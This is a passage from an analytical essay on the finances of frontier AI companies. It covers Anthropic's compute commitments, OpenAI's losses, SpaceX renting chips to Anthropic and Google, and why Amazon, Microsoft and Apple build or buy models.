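If compute is the only fixed cost, profit falls to zero when revenue is 28% below plan. A fast-growing company can miss its plan by that much without losing any customers. If it reserves enough compute for revenue to double but revenue grows by only 40%, revenue is 30% below plan and the company makes a loss.

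If Anthropic could cancel 30% of its compute, the cancellable share in Tully's seven contracts, it could keep its margin in a 30% shortfall and roughly break even in a 50% shortfall. But that 30% is a share of payments over many years, and the cancellable payments may not be due in the year when Anthropic needs to cut them. Cancelling would also leave less compute for training the next model.

Anthropic's sales are concentrated enough that a large shortfall is possible. Nolan reports that its five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing all five would cut the 19% margin to about 3%, on the milder assumption that other costs fell too. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it.

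### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It spent $34 billion, as Zitron first reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), so its operating loss was about $21 billion. Zitron puts the net loss at around $38.5 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors puts it at $60.4 billion. The two figures differ over non-operating items, which include revaluations like Anthropic's, so the operating loss is a better guide to what OpenAI pays to compete.

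In 2026 OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly, but its losses have kept growing. The table combines the OpenAI figures from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) with Anthropic's revenue and margins.

| Billions of dollars | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic's adjusted operating profit | 2.2 | 2.5 |
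| OpenAI's revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's adjusted operating loss | 10.1 | 10.9 |

OpenAI lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. These losses exclude stock-based pay, which was another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the Wall Street Journal. Between the two quarters, OpenAI added $3.3 billion of revenue and $4.1 billion of adjusted costs, or $1.24 of cost for each new dollar of revenue. Anthropic added a little over 90 cents of cost for each new dollar, leaving less than 10 cents.

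The revenue gap between the companies is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. This accounting difference cannot explain why one company makes an adjusted profit and the other loses almost $11 billion in a quarter.

### What each company has to believe

The revenue Anthropic needs each year depends heavily on when its payments fall due. At the second quarter's cost structure, it breaks even when it earns $1.49 per dollar of compute, so it would need about $1.33 trillion of revenue to break even on $895.4 billion of commitments. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is $67 billion a year, almost exactly the third quarter's revenue at an annual rate. If Anthropic had to pay within ten years, it would need twice as much each year, and within five years, four times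 as much. The even 20-year spread is the most favorable case because Anthropic will also need compute that it has not yet ordered, as Mowshowitz points out.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a bet on AI that improves AI, and says the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to achieve this. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If AI does speed up Anthropic's research that much, it makes sense to reserve compute before customers ask for it, but if rivals get the same speed-up, Anthropic may have to buy the compute just to keep its place.

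OpenAI needs growth sooner than Anthropic does. Its revenue would have to double to cover the third quarter's costs. From the second quarter to the third, revenue grew 49% and adjusted costs grew 24%. If both rates continued, OpenAI would break even in about a year, after losing nearly $30 billion more. If revenue growth slowed to 30% a quarter, still well above the second quarter's 18%, and costs kept rising at 24%, breaking even would take more than four years and over $500 billion of losses. OpenAI would surely cut its spending long before then, but the calculation shows how sensitive its plans are to growth.

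Forecasts have already gone wrong. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

### How investors keep a loss-making company in the race

A company can keep losing money as long as investors replace the cash it uses, and a high valuation lets the existing owners raise that cash while giving up less of the company. OpenAI set out to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would give new investors only about 1.6% of the company. At a tenth of that valuation, raising the same amount would give them about 14%.

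Investors have been slower to provide money than OpenAI hoped. By early December it had about $11 billion and had extended the round, according to Pritchard's *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (2026). The $11 billion roughly equals OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for one quarter, though losses differ from cash spending. OpenAI has also put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

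Anthropic had a much easier time. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, gave an estimated price of $70–78 a share. Anthropic sold the shares for $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Pritchard argues that investors can now check OpenAI's price against Anthropic's published accounts. If so, a rival's good results can make it harder for a company to stay in the race even when its own business is improving.

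Suppliers provide some of the capital. Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to an announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which is also one of its investors. Such arrangements keep developers operating despite losses, but tie them to cloud companies whose own finances are strained.

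### Whether the leaders can pay for their own lead

Anthropic's accounts give some support to the idea that the leading companies are pulling away because today's revenue pays for the next model. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so customers had paid for most of what it had spent. Anthropic also pays staff partly in shares, a cost that the cash figures leave out.

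But $3.9 billion is small beside the $65 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in May or the $81.3 billion from its share offering. So far, Anthropic's revenue has funded future models mainly by attracting investment. OpenAI does not fund itself from revenue, which covers less than half of its adjusted costs. It still grew slightly faster than Anthropic in the third quarter, helped by new models and aggressive price cuts. A rival with patient investors can thus win back customers at a loss and reduce the revenue that a self-funding leader relies on.

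Payments that Anthropic cannot cancel give it no reason to leave by choice, because it owes them whether it stays or leaves. They even make staying more attractive, because Anthropic has already committed to pay for the compute for its next model, unless another company would rent that compute at a good price. The opposite view is that the leaders have committed to costs that will eventually force one of them out.

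Fixed payments can still force a company out if it runs out of cash, and what happens then depends largely on why its revenue fell. If Anthropic lost its customers to a rival, that rival would need more chips, so Anthropic might be able to pass on its capacity and make an orderly exit. In an industry-wide slump, nobody would want the spare capacity, and investors would be least willing to help. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic compute and own large stakes in it, so they would have reason to let it pay later, but a slump would hurt them too.

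On the 2026 figures, Anthropic is unlikely to run out of cash soon, and its largest risk is the capacity it has reserved for later years. OpenAI is more exposed in the short term. Even with a competitive model and growing sales, it could have to cut its frontier work if investors declined to cover another year of losses.

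## Why SpaceX rents chips to its rivals

SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, is under less financial pressure than OpenAI. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, enough to keep training for some time. But Anthropic and Google pay so much to rent its chips that keeping them for Grok now means giving up a lot of rental income.

### How SpaceX became a landlord

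SpaceX bought Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. Its prospectus, the *S-1/A*, groups the data centres, Grok and the social network X into one "AI segment". In 2025 that segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, and it spent $12.7 billion on data centres and other capital goods. The segment that contains Starlink, the satellite internet service, made $4.4 billion that year, which would not have covered the AI loss.

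xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, proved hard to use alongside the newer ones. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to connect the site to two campuses more than 10 miles away. Colossus 1 also had an ageing network and a mix of Nvidia chip generations, while the newer sites used a single one.

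These problems matter most in training. When many chips train one model, they repeatedly exchange results before starting the next step, so one slow chip or connection holds up all the others. Answering users' requests takes much less coordination, because a small group of chips can handle each request on its own. A site that is awkward for training Grok can therefore still be valuable to another company.

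In May, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. By June, the contract covered about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus II, the newer complex where SpaceX was training its next model. SpaceX was now renting out some of its better capacity too, and that month it signed a second large contract, with Google. Technical trouble only partly explains these later deals.

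In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding tool. The same day, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. A new team of rocket engineers then took over the data centres, and their approach could slow the expansion, according to The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*.

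By late November Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, an image and video generator, and warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting chips, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). He also reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (*Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, IBTimes UK, 2026).

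The New York Times reported on November 23, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Musk had told SpaceX staff the company was falling behind in AI (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*). Musk said that earnings per chip mattered more than benchmark scores, and that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out. He seems to have mentioned renting as a warning to his engineers, which is odd given how much SpaceX was making from it.

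### The rental contracts

Anthropic's contract grew a great deal between June and October. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms each company filed.

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | about $800 million |
| End of contract | May 2029 | 2029 | about 2029 |
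| Earliest date to give notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other | January 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December, and could pay up to $120.5 billion in total. The Google figure comes from the New York Times. The June contract set Google's rent higher, at $920 million a month, but let Google accept fewer chips for a lower fee if SpaceX missed a September deadline. A late delivery could explain the difference.

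SpaceX and Anthropic can each cancel the deal on 90 days' notice. Musk wrote that SpaceX asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point", as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported. When the Securities and Exchange Commission asked whether SpaceX should have filed the contracts as exhibits, SpaceX answered that it did not depend on Anthropic, since either company could cancel and SpaceX could easily find other customers during a chip shortage.

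That answer is less convincing now than it was in June. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. Under the later terms, SpaceX also can't take back any of the chips before about April 2027.

### Why the accounts do not show what Grok earns

The AI segment had operating income of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the first quarter, before the rentals began, it lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to compute leases, Cursor and Grok together, so the growth is not evidence that Grok alone has become a good business.

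The second quarter shows more clearly how the rest of the segment was doing, because SpaceX did not yet own Cursor. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), new cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion. Everything else, including X, brought in about $960 million, about $140 million more than in the first quarter. The new contracts therefore accounted for more than 90% of the segment's growth.

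If Anthropic paid $5 billion in the third quarter, about $2.5 billion of the segment's revenue came from Google's rent, Cursor, X and Grok. Grok's revenue could be almost any part of that. Grok's profit is even harder to estimate, because the rentals also have costs, such as electricity and wear on the chips. If SpaceX kept half of Anthropic's rent as profit, the rest of the segment lost about $2.1 billion, and if it kept 30%, the rest lost about $1.1 billion.

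Renting compute to Anthropic and Google should provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue once it delivers all the capacity. The two contracts would then bring in $11.7 billion a quarter, compared with the $9.5 billion that SpaceX took in from all its customers except Anthropic in the third quarter. Udinmwen reports that the two companies already provide more than half, but Anthropic's share in the third quarter was about a third.

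### What taking the chips back would cost

Once delivery is complete, Anthropic and Google will together pay SpaceX about $3.9 billion a month, or $46.8 billion a year. SpaceX would give up this revenue if it took all the chips back for Grok. The chips' purchase price is a sunk cost, and SpaceX has to power and maintain them either way.

A better Grok would have to earn more than $46.8 billion to replace the rent, since a model business also has to pay for staff, sales and everything else besides compute. At Anthropic these costs took about 33% of revenue in the second quarter. If they took the same share at SpaceX,

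revenue needed = rent given up ÷ (1 − 0.33) = $46.8 billion ÷ 0.67 ≈ $70 billion a year.

To match what it can get by renting chips to Anthropic, SpaceX would need to build an AI business about as large as Anthropic, on top of what Grok already earns. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year and OpenAI's at $40 billion. SpaceX's whole AI segment, excluding Anthropic's rent, was taking in about $10 billion a year.

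SpaceX could, however, keep some of the chips for itself and rent out the rest. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or roughly $3,850 per chip. The largest training run that Epoch AI considered plausible for GPT-4.5 would have used 100,000 chips for 165 days. At Anthropic's rent, a run of that size would cost SpaceX about $2.1 billion in lost income, which is far more manageable than giving up the rent on every chip.

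But the final training run is a small part of the work. If SpaceX divided its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, when final runs used about a tenth of it, the lost rent would rise to around $21 billion. The new model would then have to bring in about $31 billion over its lifetime to cover the rent and its other costs, not counting any chips set aside to run it for users. Frontier runs have also become larger since GPT-4.5. Taking back some of the chips would cost SpaceX less than taking back all of them, but it would still require a model that sells far better than Grok seems to.

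### Revenue per GPU as a signal to leave

AI companies do most of their training and inference on graphics processing units (GPUs). In *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, Ehsan (2026) writes that Musk measures success in AI by the revenue each GPU earns, and points out that SpaceX may do best by this measure if it helps its rivals.

Under the June terms, Anthropic's rent came to about $46,000 per GPU a year. If a third of Grok's revenue goes on costs other than compute, Grok has to bring in about $69,000 per GPU a year to match that. A company whose own products earn less than that per GPU for several generations of models would make more money by renting out its chips, which is the usual reason to leave a market.

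The measure is biased against research, though, when it is applied month by month. A GPU that spends half a year training a model earns nothing until the model is on sale, while a rented one earns money from the first day. A manager who always assigned chips to the work that currently earns the most would never train a model. It is fairer to compare the rent with everything a model earns over its lifetime, including what it adds to products such as X and Cursor. But those earnings have to be forecast, while the rent is set in a signed contract, so renting is easier to argue for inside the company.

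A shortage of chips pushes up rents, which makes this comparison harder for every company that owns chips. If the rent for a GPU rose from $46,000 to $60,000 a year, a developer training on 100,000 of its own GPUs would give up another $1.4 billion a year in rental income. This applies to the chips SpaceX has kept for Grok as well as those it has rented out. A developer that rents its chips pays the increase in cash, as Anthropic did for its short-term compute.

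The shortage hurts some developers more than others. Anthropic earns enough relative to its compute bill to pay a rent that a developer with a less popular model could never earn back. Chips therefore tend to go to stronger developers, even when a weaker one built the data centre. If the stronger developer uses them to improve its models, the gap widens and the weaker one has even more reason to accept the next offer. This is one way the number of frontier developers could fall without any of them running out of money.

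The rent can also help an owner stay in the race. At full delivery, SpaceX will receive more rent each year than its AI segment was spending on capital goods in early 2026, about $31 billion at an annual rate. It could use the money to build newer data centres for Grok while its rivals rent the old ones. A chip shortage gives an owner both a stronger financial reason to leave the race and more money to stay in it, so the outcome depends on how much its managers want to compete.

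### Whether SpaceX is leaving the frontier

SpaceX has kept training models and adding compute. It released Grok 4.5 in July, two months after its first deal with Anthropic. According to a prospectus passage quoted in Willison (2026), Grok 5 was in training at Colossus II, and SpaceX could rent out chips alongside its own work. The company's compute capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts in the second quarter, up from 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier, and Colossus 1 accounted for only about a fifth of the total.

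The contracts have since grown, so this evidence from the summer is now weaker. At the June price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000 GPUs, although the real number is lower if the added chips are newer and more expensive. SpaceX may still have plenty left for training, but it no longer reserves Colossus II for its own use.

The right to cancel is better evidence that SpaceX wants to be able to return. A company that had given up on Grok would normally prefer customers who could not leave, because a long lease protects its rental income, but SpaceX asked for a short one. But by October it had agreed to wait longer for the chips in exchange for much more money, which suggests that it does not expect to need them soon. The clause also lets SpaceX recover only the chips. If good researchers leave because they see their projects losing out to paying customers, SpaceX will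 not be able to replace them in 90 days.

The cuts to Grok Imagine are weak evidence that SpaceX is leaving the race, since they could free chips and staff for the main model. SpaceX's use of Anthropic's Claude in Grok Bot is a worse sign, because a company confident in its own model would have little reason to put a rival's into a product that carries the Grok name. It suggests that SpaceX, like many other customers, sometimes finds Claude the better choice. Still, a company can buy a model for one product and keep training its own, and having to keep paying Anthropic would give SpaceX a stronger motive to catch up.

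On balance, SpaceX has not left the race. It is still training general-purpose models, and Musk's complaints suggest that he wants to win. But SpaceX could gradually make a partial exit without announcing it, if it rented each new batch of chips to whichever customer paid most and left only the remainder for Grok.

Anthropic may make the decision for SpaceX. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that the payments due under Anthropic's longer-term compute contracts rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028. As that capacity arrives, Anthropic will need SpaceX's chips less, and it can give notice just as SpaceX can. If the shortage has eased by then and no other customer will pay as much, SpaceX will lose a large part of its income, but it will also give up much less rent by using the chips to train Grok.

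## Why Amazon, Microsoft and Apple use other companies' models

Amazon also rents chips to AI developers that compete with it, but it could pay for a frontier model more easily than SpaceX can. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made an operating profit of $16.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Gerut, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026). Yet Amazon stopped developing most of its own models in July, the same month it announced those results.

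### Amazon drops most of its models

Amazon had launched its Nova family of models in December 2024. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* (2026), it cut the high-end Premier and Omni models, a video generator and an image generator. Existing customers could keep using these models, but Amazon would no longer improve them, an arrangement some staff called "keep the lights on". Amazon kept two other Nova models, as well as a customisation service and a tool for building software agents.

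Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence organisation and closed the group's San Francisco site, which had about 80 people at its peak, according to GeekWire. The site's first staff came from the start-up Adept. Amazon moved researchers and computing power to a single frontier project (Wilkins, *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure*, 2026). Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley robotics researcher who joined Amazon in 2024, leads the project.

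Amazon's Nova models had cost a lot to run for what they returned. Peter DeSantis, who took charge of Amazon's AI models, chips and quantum computing in December 2025, admitted in June that the models "haven't been at the frontier". He hoped to use Amazon's own chips and data to close the gap within a year, according to *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

Wilkins treats the cuts as an admission of failure, while The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* says that Amazon is not leaving the race. Amazon's next model supports The Decoder's reading. On December 1, at its annual cloud conference, AWS released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time. Gillin's *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026) reports that DeSantis called Ergo "not quite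 as good" as the latest closed models but said it was ahead of the best from a few months earlier.

If DeSantis is right, Ergo meets the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model, which allows a developer to trail the leaders by most of a year. But most of the evidence comes from Amazon. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Amazon now develops fewer models but seems to have moved closer to the frontier, so the July cuts look more like a change of focus than a partial exit.

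### Why Amazon still wants its own model

On Amazon's July earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said the company could have "a wildly successful business" without a leading model of its own, according to VectorShift's transcript. He expected models to overtake one another, so customers would want access to all of them. Many are available through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running its own and other developers' models. Customers spent more on Bedrock that quarter than in all previous quarters combined.

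Jassy then said Amazon was building a frontier model anyway, for three reasons. The model would give Amazon more control over the cost of its own consumer products and help keep prices down for customers. Amazon could train it for the tasks that mattered most to its customers and staff. Amazon would also have some control over speed.

A supermarket sells its own brand of coffee for similar reasons. Its coffee doesn't need to be the best, and it still sells other brands, but having its own limits what suppliers can charge. Ergo fits this strategy. Anyone can download it for free, and AWS charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run it. Amazon can make money by running Ergo for customers even if it earns nothing from the model itself.

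Jassy also predicted that "at least a half dozen" comparably good models would exist within a few years, one of them Amazon's. That is more than the three or four companies that Dario Amodei expects. Jassy's forecast favors Amazon's business, which includes selling access to other companies' models.

### Microsoft builds models while others lead

Microsoft and Amazon each hold large investments in both OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company, a share that later funding rounds will have reduced. The restructuring agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence independently, so it had relied on OpenAI partly because of their earlier contract.

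Microsoft has since released its own MAI models, which it says it built from scratch. In a June 2026 interview, summarised by 卜 in *微软CEO深度访谈*, chief executive Satya Nadella said that Microsoft divided its scarce chips among cloud customers, its own products and internal research, and that it had turned down "easy money" from selling raw computing power to new AI labs. He also argued that a cloud company should not depend on a model developer as its main customer, because the leading labs would eventually build their own infrastructure.

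Nadella was willing to give up rental income to keep chips for Microsoft's own work, which includes products such as its office software as well as training models. This is nearly the opposite of SpaceX's policy, although OpenAI was already a very large customer of Microsoft's.

In his public remarks in 2026, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has put less weight on having the best model. Business Today's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026) reports that in June he favoured cheaper models and more control for users, and warned against dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic. In a December essay, "The Two Frontiers of Intelligence", he argued that most companies do not need the smartest model. In *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, Hunt (2026) finds the argument strong but also convenient for Microsoft, which sells the AI assistant Copilot.

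Microsoft's researchers describe a more ambitious plan. In August, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, talked about building frontier models and a long-term mission of "self-sufficiency". Both positions make sense if Microsoft wants to be able to do without OpenAI but sees no need to beat it. Herrera notes that Microsoft has so far aimed some of its models at specific uses such as transcription, which does little to show that it can reach the frontier.

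### Whether Apple had anything to leave

Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Gemini and would help power a new version of Siri. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. OpenAI spent five times as much on research compute in 2024.

Apple had trained its own models, including small ones that run on a phone. But in its own 2025 tests, its larger server model did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then a year old. Apple also spent about $13 billion on all capital goods in its 2025 financial year, far too little to match the leaders' data centres.

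A company exits the race when it stops trying to build a frontier model, even if it never built one. Amazon would exit if it disbanded Abbeel's team, for example. Apple's deal with Google is a weaker example of exit because Apple never spent as much as such an attempt requires. The deal therefore doesn't reduce the number of frontier developers, but it makes Apple, one of the few companies rich enough to enter, less likely to try.

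### The make-or-buy decision

Each of these companies can build a frontier model or buy the use of someone else's. Financially, building makes sense when

(p − c) × U + V ≥ F + D.

Here p is the supplier's price per million tokens, c is what the company would pay per million tokens to run its own model, and U is how many million tokens its products use in a year. V is the value of any outside sales and of protection against a supplier. F is the yearly cost of staying at the frontier, and D is what the company loses from its dealings with rival developers, such as cloud income and the value of its shares in them.

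Suppose a frontier model costs $10 billion a year, a supplier charges $5 per million tokens, and running the company's own model costs $1 per million. If V and D are zero, building is cheaper only if the company uses more than 2.5 quadrillion tokens a year. If the supplier cuts its price to $2, the threshold rises to 10 quadrillion. When competition between suppliers lowers prices, building a model is harder to justify, even for a very heavy user.

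The largest part of F may be the revenue a company could get by renting out the chips instead. Jassy said that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027. He also said that servers pay for themselves in a little less than three years, and that customers now reserve most AI capacity for at least five years. At that rate of payback, $10 billion of servers brings in at least $3.3 billion a year, which Amazon gives up if it uses them for its own research. Amazon also can't reclaim rented chips as easily as SpaceX can, because it has promised much of its capacity to customers for years.

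Amazon spent $7.6 billion more on property and equipment over the 12 months to June than its operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion*. It could still borrow to build a frontier model, but the model would compete for funds with data centres that customers have already reserved.

Cloud income from rivals also makes D large. The Next Web puts OpenAI's compute commitments to AWS at $138 billion and Anthropic's at more than $100 billion. If all of that is in AWS's $496 billion backlog of signed contracts, the two labs account for nearly half of it. Amazon also sells their models. In December it began offering Claude inside customers' own data centres, according to *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026).

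But Amazon wouldn't lose all this income by building its own model. A customer who switches from Claude to Amazon's model on Bedrock still pays AWS, and the labs need chips too badly to leave over a competing product. The lost income would matter most if Amazon's model became good enough to take a large share of the labs' sales, or if Amazon took back chips that the labs want to rent.

The table compares the three companies' positions.

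| | Amazon | Microsoft | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own models | Ergo, some Nova models | MAI | Small models for its devices |
| Outside models it uses or sells | Claude, GPT, many open-weight models | GPT, Claude | Gemini |
| Cloud income from rival developers | Large | Large | None |
| Known stake in a leading AI lab | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | None |

Apple has the simplest reason to buy a model, which is that it would save money. Amazon and Microsoft have a further reason because they profit when their suppliers do well, whereas Apple earns nothing from Google's success in AI.

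### How a stake in a rival weakens the reason to compete

In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its investment in Anthropic. That was more than three times AWS's operating profit. The gain was largely on paper, but Amazon's investment could lose value if its own model takes customers from Claude.

The earlier Cournot model, where S is the size of the market, shows how this affects the choice to enter. Suppose one developer already serves the whole market and a cloud company owns a share s of that developer. If the cloud company stays out, the developer earns S/4 before fixed costs, and the cloud company's share of that is sS/4.

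If the cloud company enters, each extra unit that it sells lowers the price for both firms. It now counts a fraction s of its rival's loss as its own, so it holds back. In equilibrium it sells only 1 − s times as much as its rival, and its combined earnings from the two businesses are S/(3 − s)². Entry is worthwhile only if the fixed cost is below

S × [1/(3 − s)² − s/4].

With S = 100, a company with no stake in its rival would pay up to 11.1 to enter the market. A company with a 10% stake would pay up to 9.4, and one with a 27% stake only 6.7. If the fixed cost is 8, the first two companies enter and the third stays out, although all three are equally good at building models.

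The effect is smaller when other developers compete in the market, because they hold down the rival's profits whether or not the investor enters. With two existing developers, the most the investor would pay to enter falls by 13% if it owns 10% of one, and by 25% if it owns 10% of both. Amazon and Microsoft have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have fewer ways to compete without reducing the value of their own investments.

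The calculation assumes that managers treat a dollar of investment gains like a dollar of profit. They may care more about the business they run, and the company can sell its shares. Owning a stake also doesn't have to make a company leave the race. Amazon, for example, could spend some of its gains from Anthropic's rise on its own research. The clearest sign that the stakes had reduced competition would be a company withholding a promising model from customers, and there is no public evidence that Amazon or Microsoft has done so.

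### The case against depending on a supplier

A company that owns a stake in its model supplier gets part of the supplier's profits, but the stake doesn't guarantee it a supply of models. Siegler argues that if frontier models still matter most, Amazon and Microsoft will want to own one so that they don't depend on others. The supplier could raise its prices, and a company whose products already depend on one model may need months to switch. Its shares in the supplier would return only a fraction of the increase.

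A supplier can also refuse to sell. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding start-up Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice. Anthropic would find it much harder to cut off Amazon and Microsoft, because it needs their chips and sells through their clouds. But even a friendly supplier may hold a model back, as both leading labs did in the summer of 2026.

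Companies lose expertise more slowly, and it is harder to regain. Researchers who have trained several generations of large models have knowledge that a company doesn't get by licensing a model, and they tend to leave once their employer stops training its own. Because it would be expensive to start training again, a team like Abbeel's could be worth keeping even if it lost money.

A company can protect itself against supplier price increases with a fallback model that is good enough to switch to, even if it isn't the best. If the company pays its suppliers $4 billion a year and sees a one-in-five chance that they will double the price, the expected extra cost is $0.8 billion a year. A fallback that prevented this would be worth up to that much each year. A cheap open-weight model from another developer might offer the same protection, which weakens this reason for keeping a team.

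Buying is also safest while many developers are selling. With Jassy's half dozen comparable models, no supplier could charge Amazon much more than the others, as either supplier could if there were only two. Each company that decides to buy models instead of building them removes a possible supplier for everyone else. A choice that is sensible for Apple or Microsoft alone can therefore make the market more concentrated and leave all the buyers with less bargaining power.

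### Telling a real attempt from insurance

Companies say much the same in public whether they are building a model as insurance or trying to lead. How a company divides its chips during a shortage is better evidence of its aim, because any chip used for research could have gone to a paying customer. Amazon's total capital spending, planned at $220 billion for 2026, is weak evidence because most of it serves AWS customers. If the share of chips going to Abbeel's team grew as fast as the leading labs' training compute, that would suggest a real attempt to lead. A steady chip budget would look more like insurance, because the team would fall further behind each year.

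Another test of a company's models is how it uses them in its own products. Amazon and Microsoft can choose among nearly all the leading models for their assistants and coding tools. If they moved the hardest tasks to their own models without a drop in quality, that would show that their models could compete. Using their own models only for simple, high-volume work would save money but would not show that those models were near the frontier.

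One good release would not show that Amazon can keep up, because a follower can catch up once by copying known methods. The next two or three generations will be better evidence. DeSantis's target gives Amazon until about June 2027 to close the gap. If Amazon misses it, its response will help show its aim, since a company trying to lead would train a larger successor, while one that wanted insurance could stop at a model as good as Ergo.

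By these tests, Amazon has made the stronger case so far. It gave up other models to concentrate on one project, and has since released a large general-purpose model that it says is only months behind. Microsoft has the money and says it aims to be self-sufficient, but it has yet to show a general-purpose model that customers choose over models from the labs it partly owns.

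## How Inflection, Adept and Character.AI left

Between March and August 2024, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all gave up trying to build frontier models. Each made a deal in which a much larger company licensed the startup's technology and hired some of its staff. The three had no other business to fund their research, whereas Microsoft and Amazon can pay for frontier research out of their other profits for years.

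| | Inflection | Adept | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger company | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| Date of deal | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 |
| Money raised before the deal | $1.5 billion | Over $415 million | $150 million in its 2023 round |
| Reported size of deal | $650 million | Undisclosed | $2.7 billion |
| Staff who moved | Almost all | About two-thirds | About 30 of 130 |

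Marketing AI Institute gives the two Inflection sums. TechCrunch's *Amazon hires founders away from AI startup Adept* (2024) gives the Adept total, and The Information's *Before Google’s $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* gives the size of the Google deal.

### What each company gave up

Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. Its free chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a friendly companion. Inflection's last model before its deal with Microsoft did fairly well on standard tests, but Pi struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Maginative's *Inflection AI Pivots as CEO Mustafa Suleyman Joins Microsoft*. One party to the deal told the UK's competition regulator that the deal let the team keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's money.

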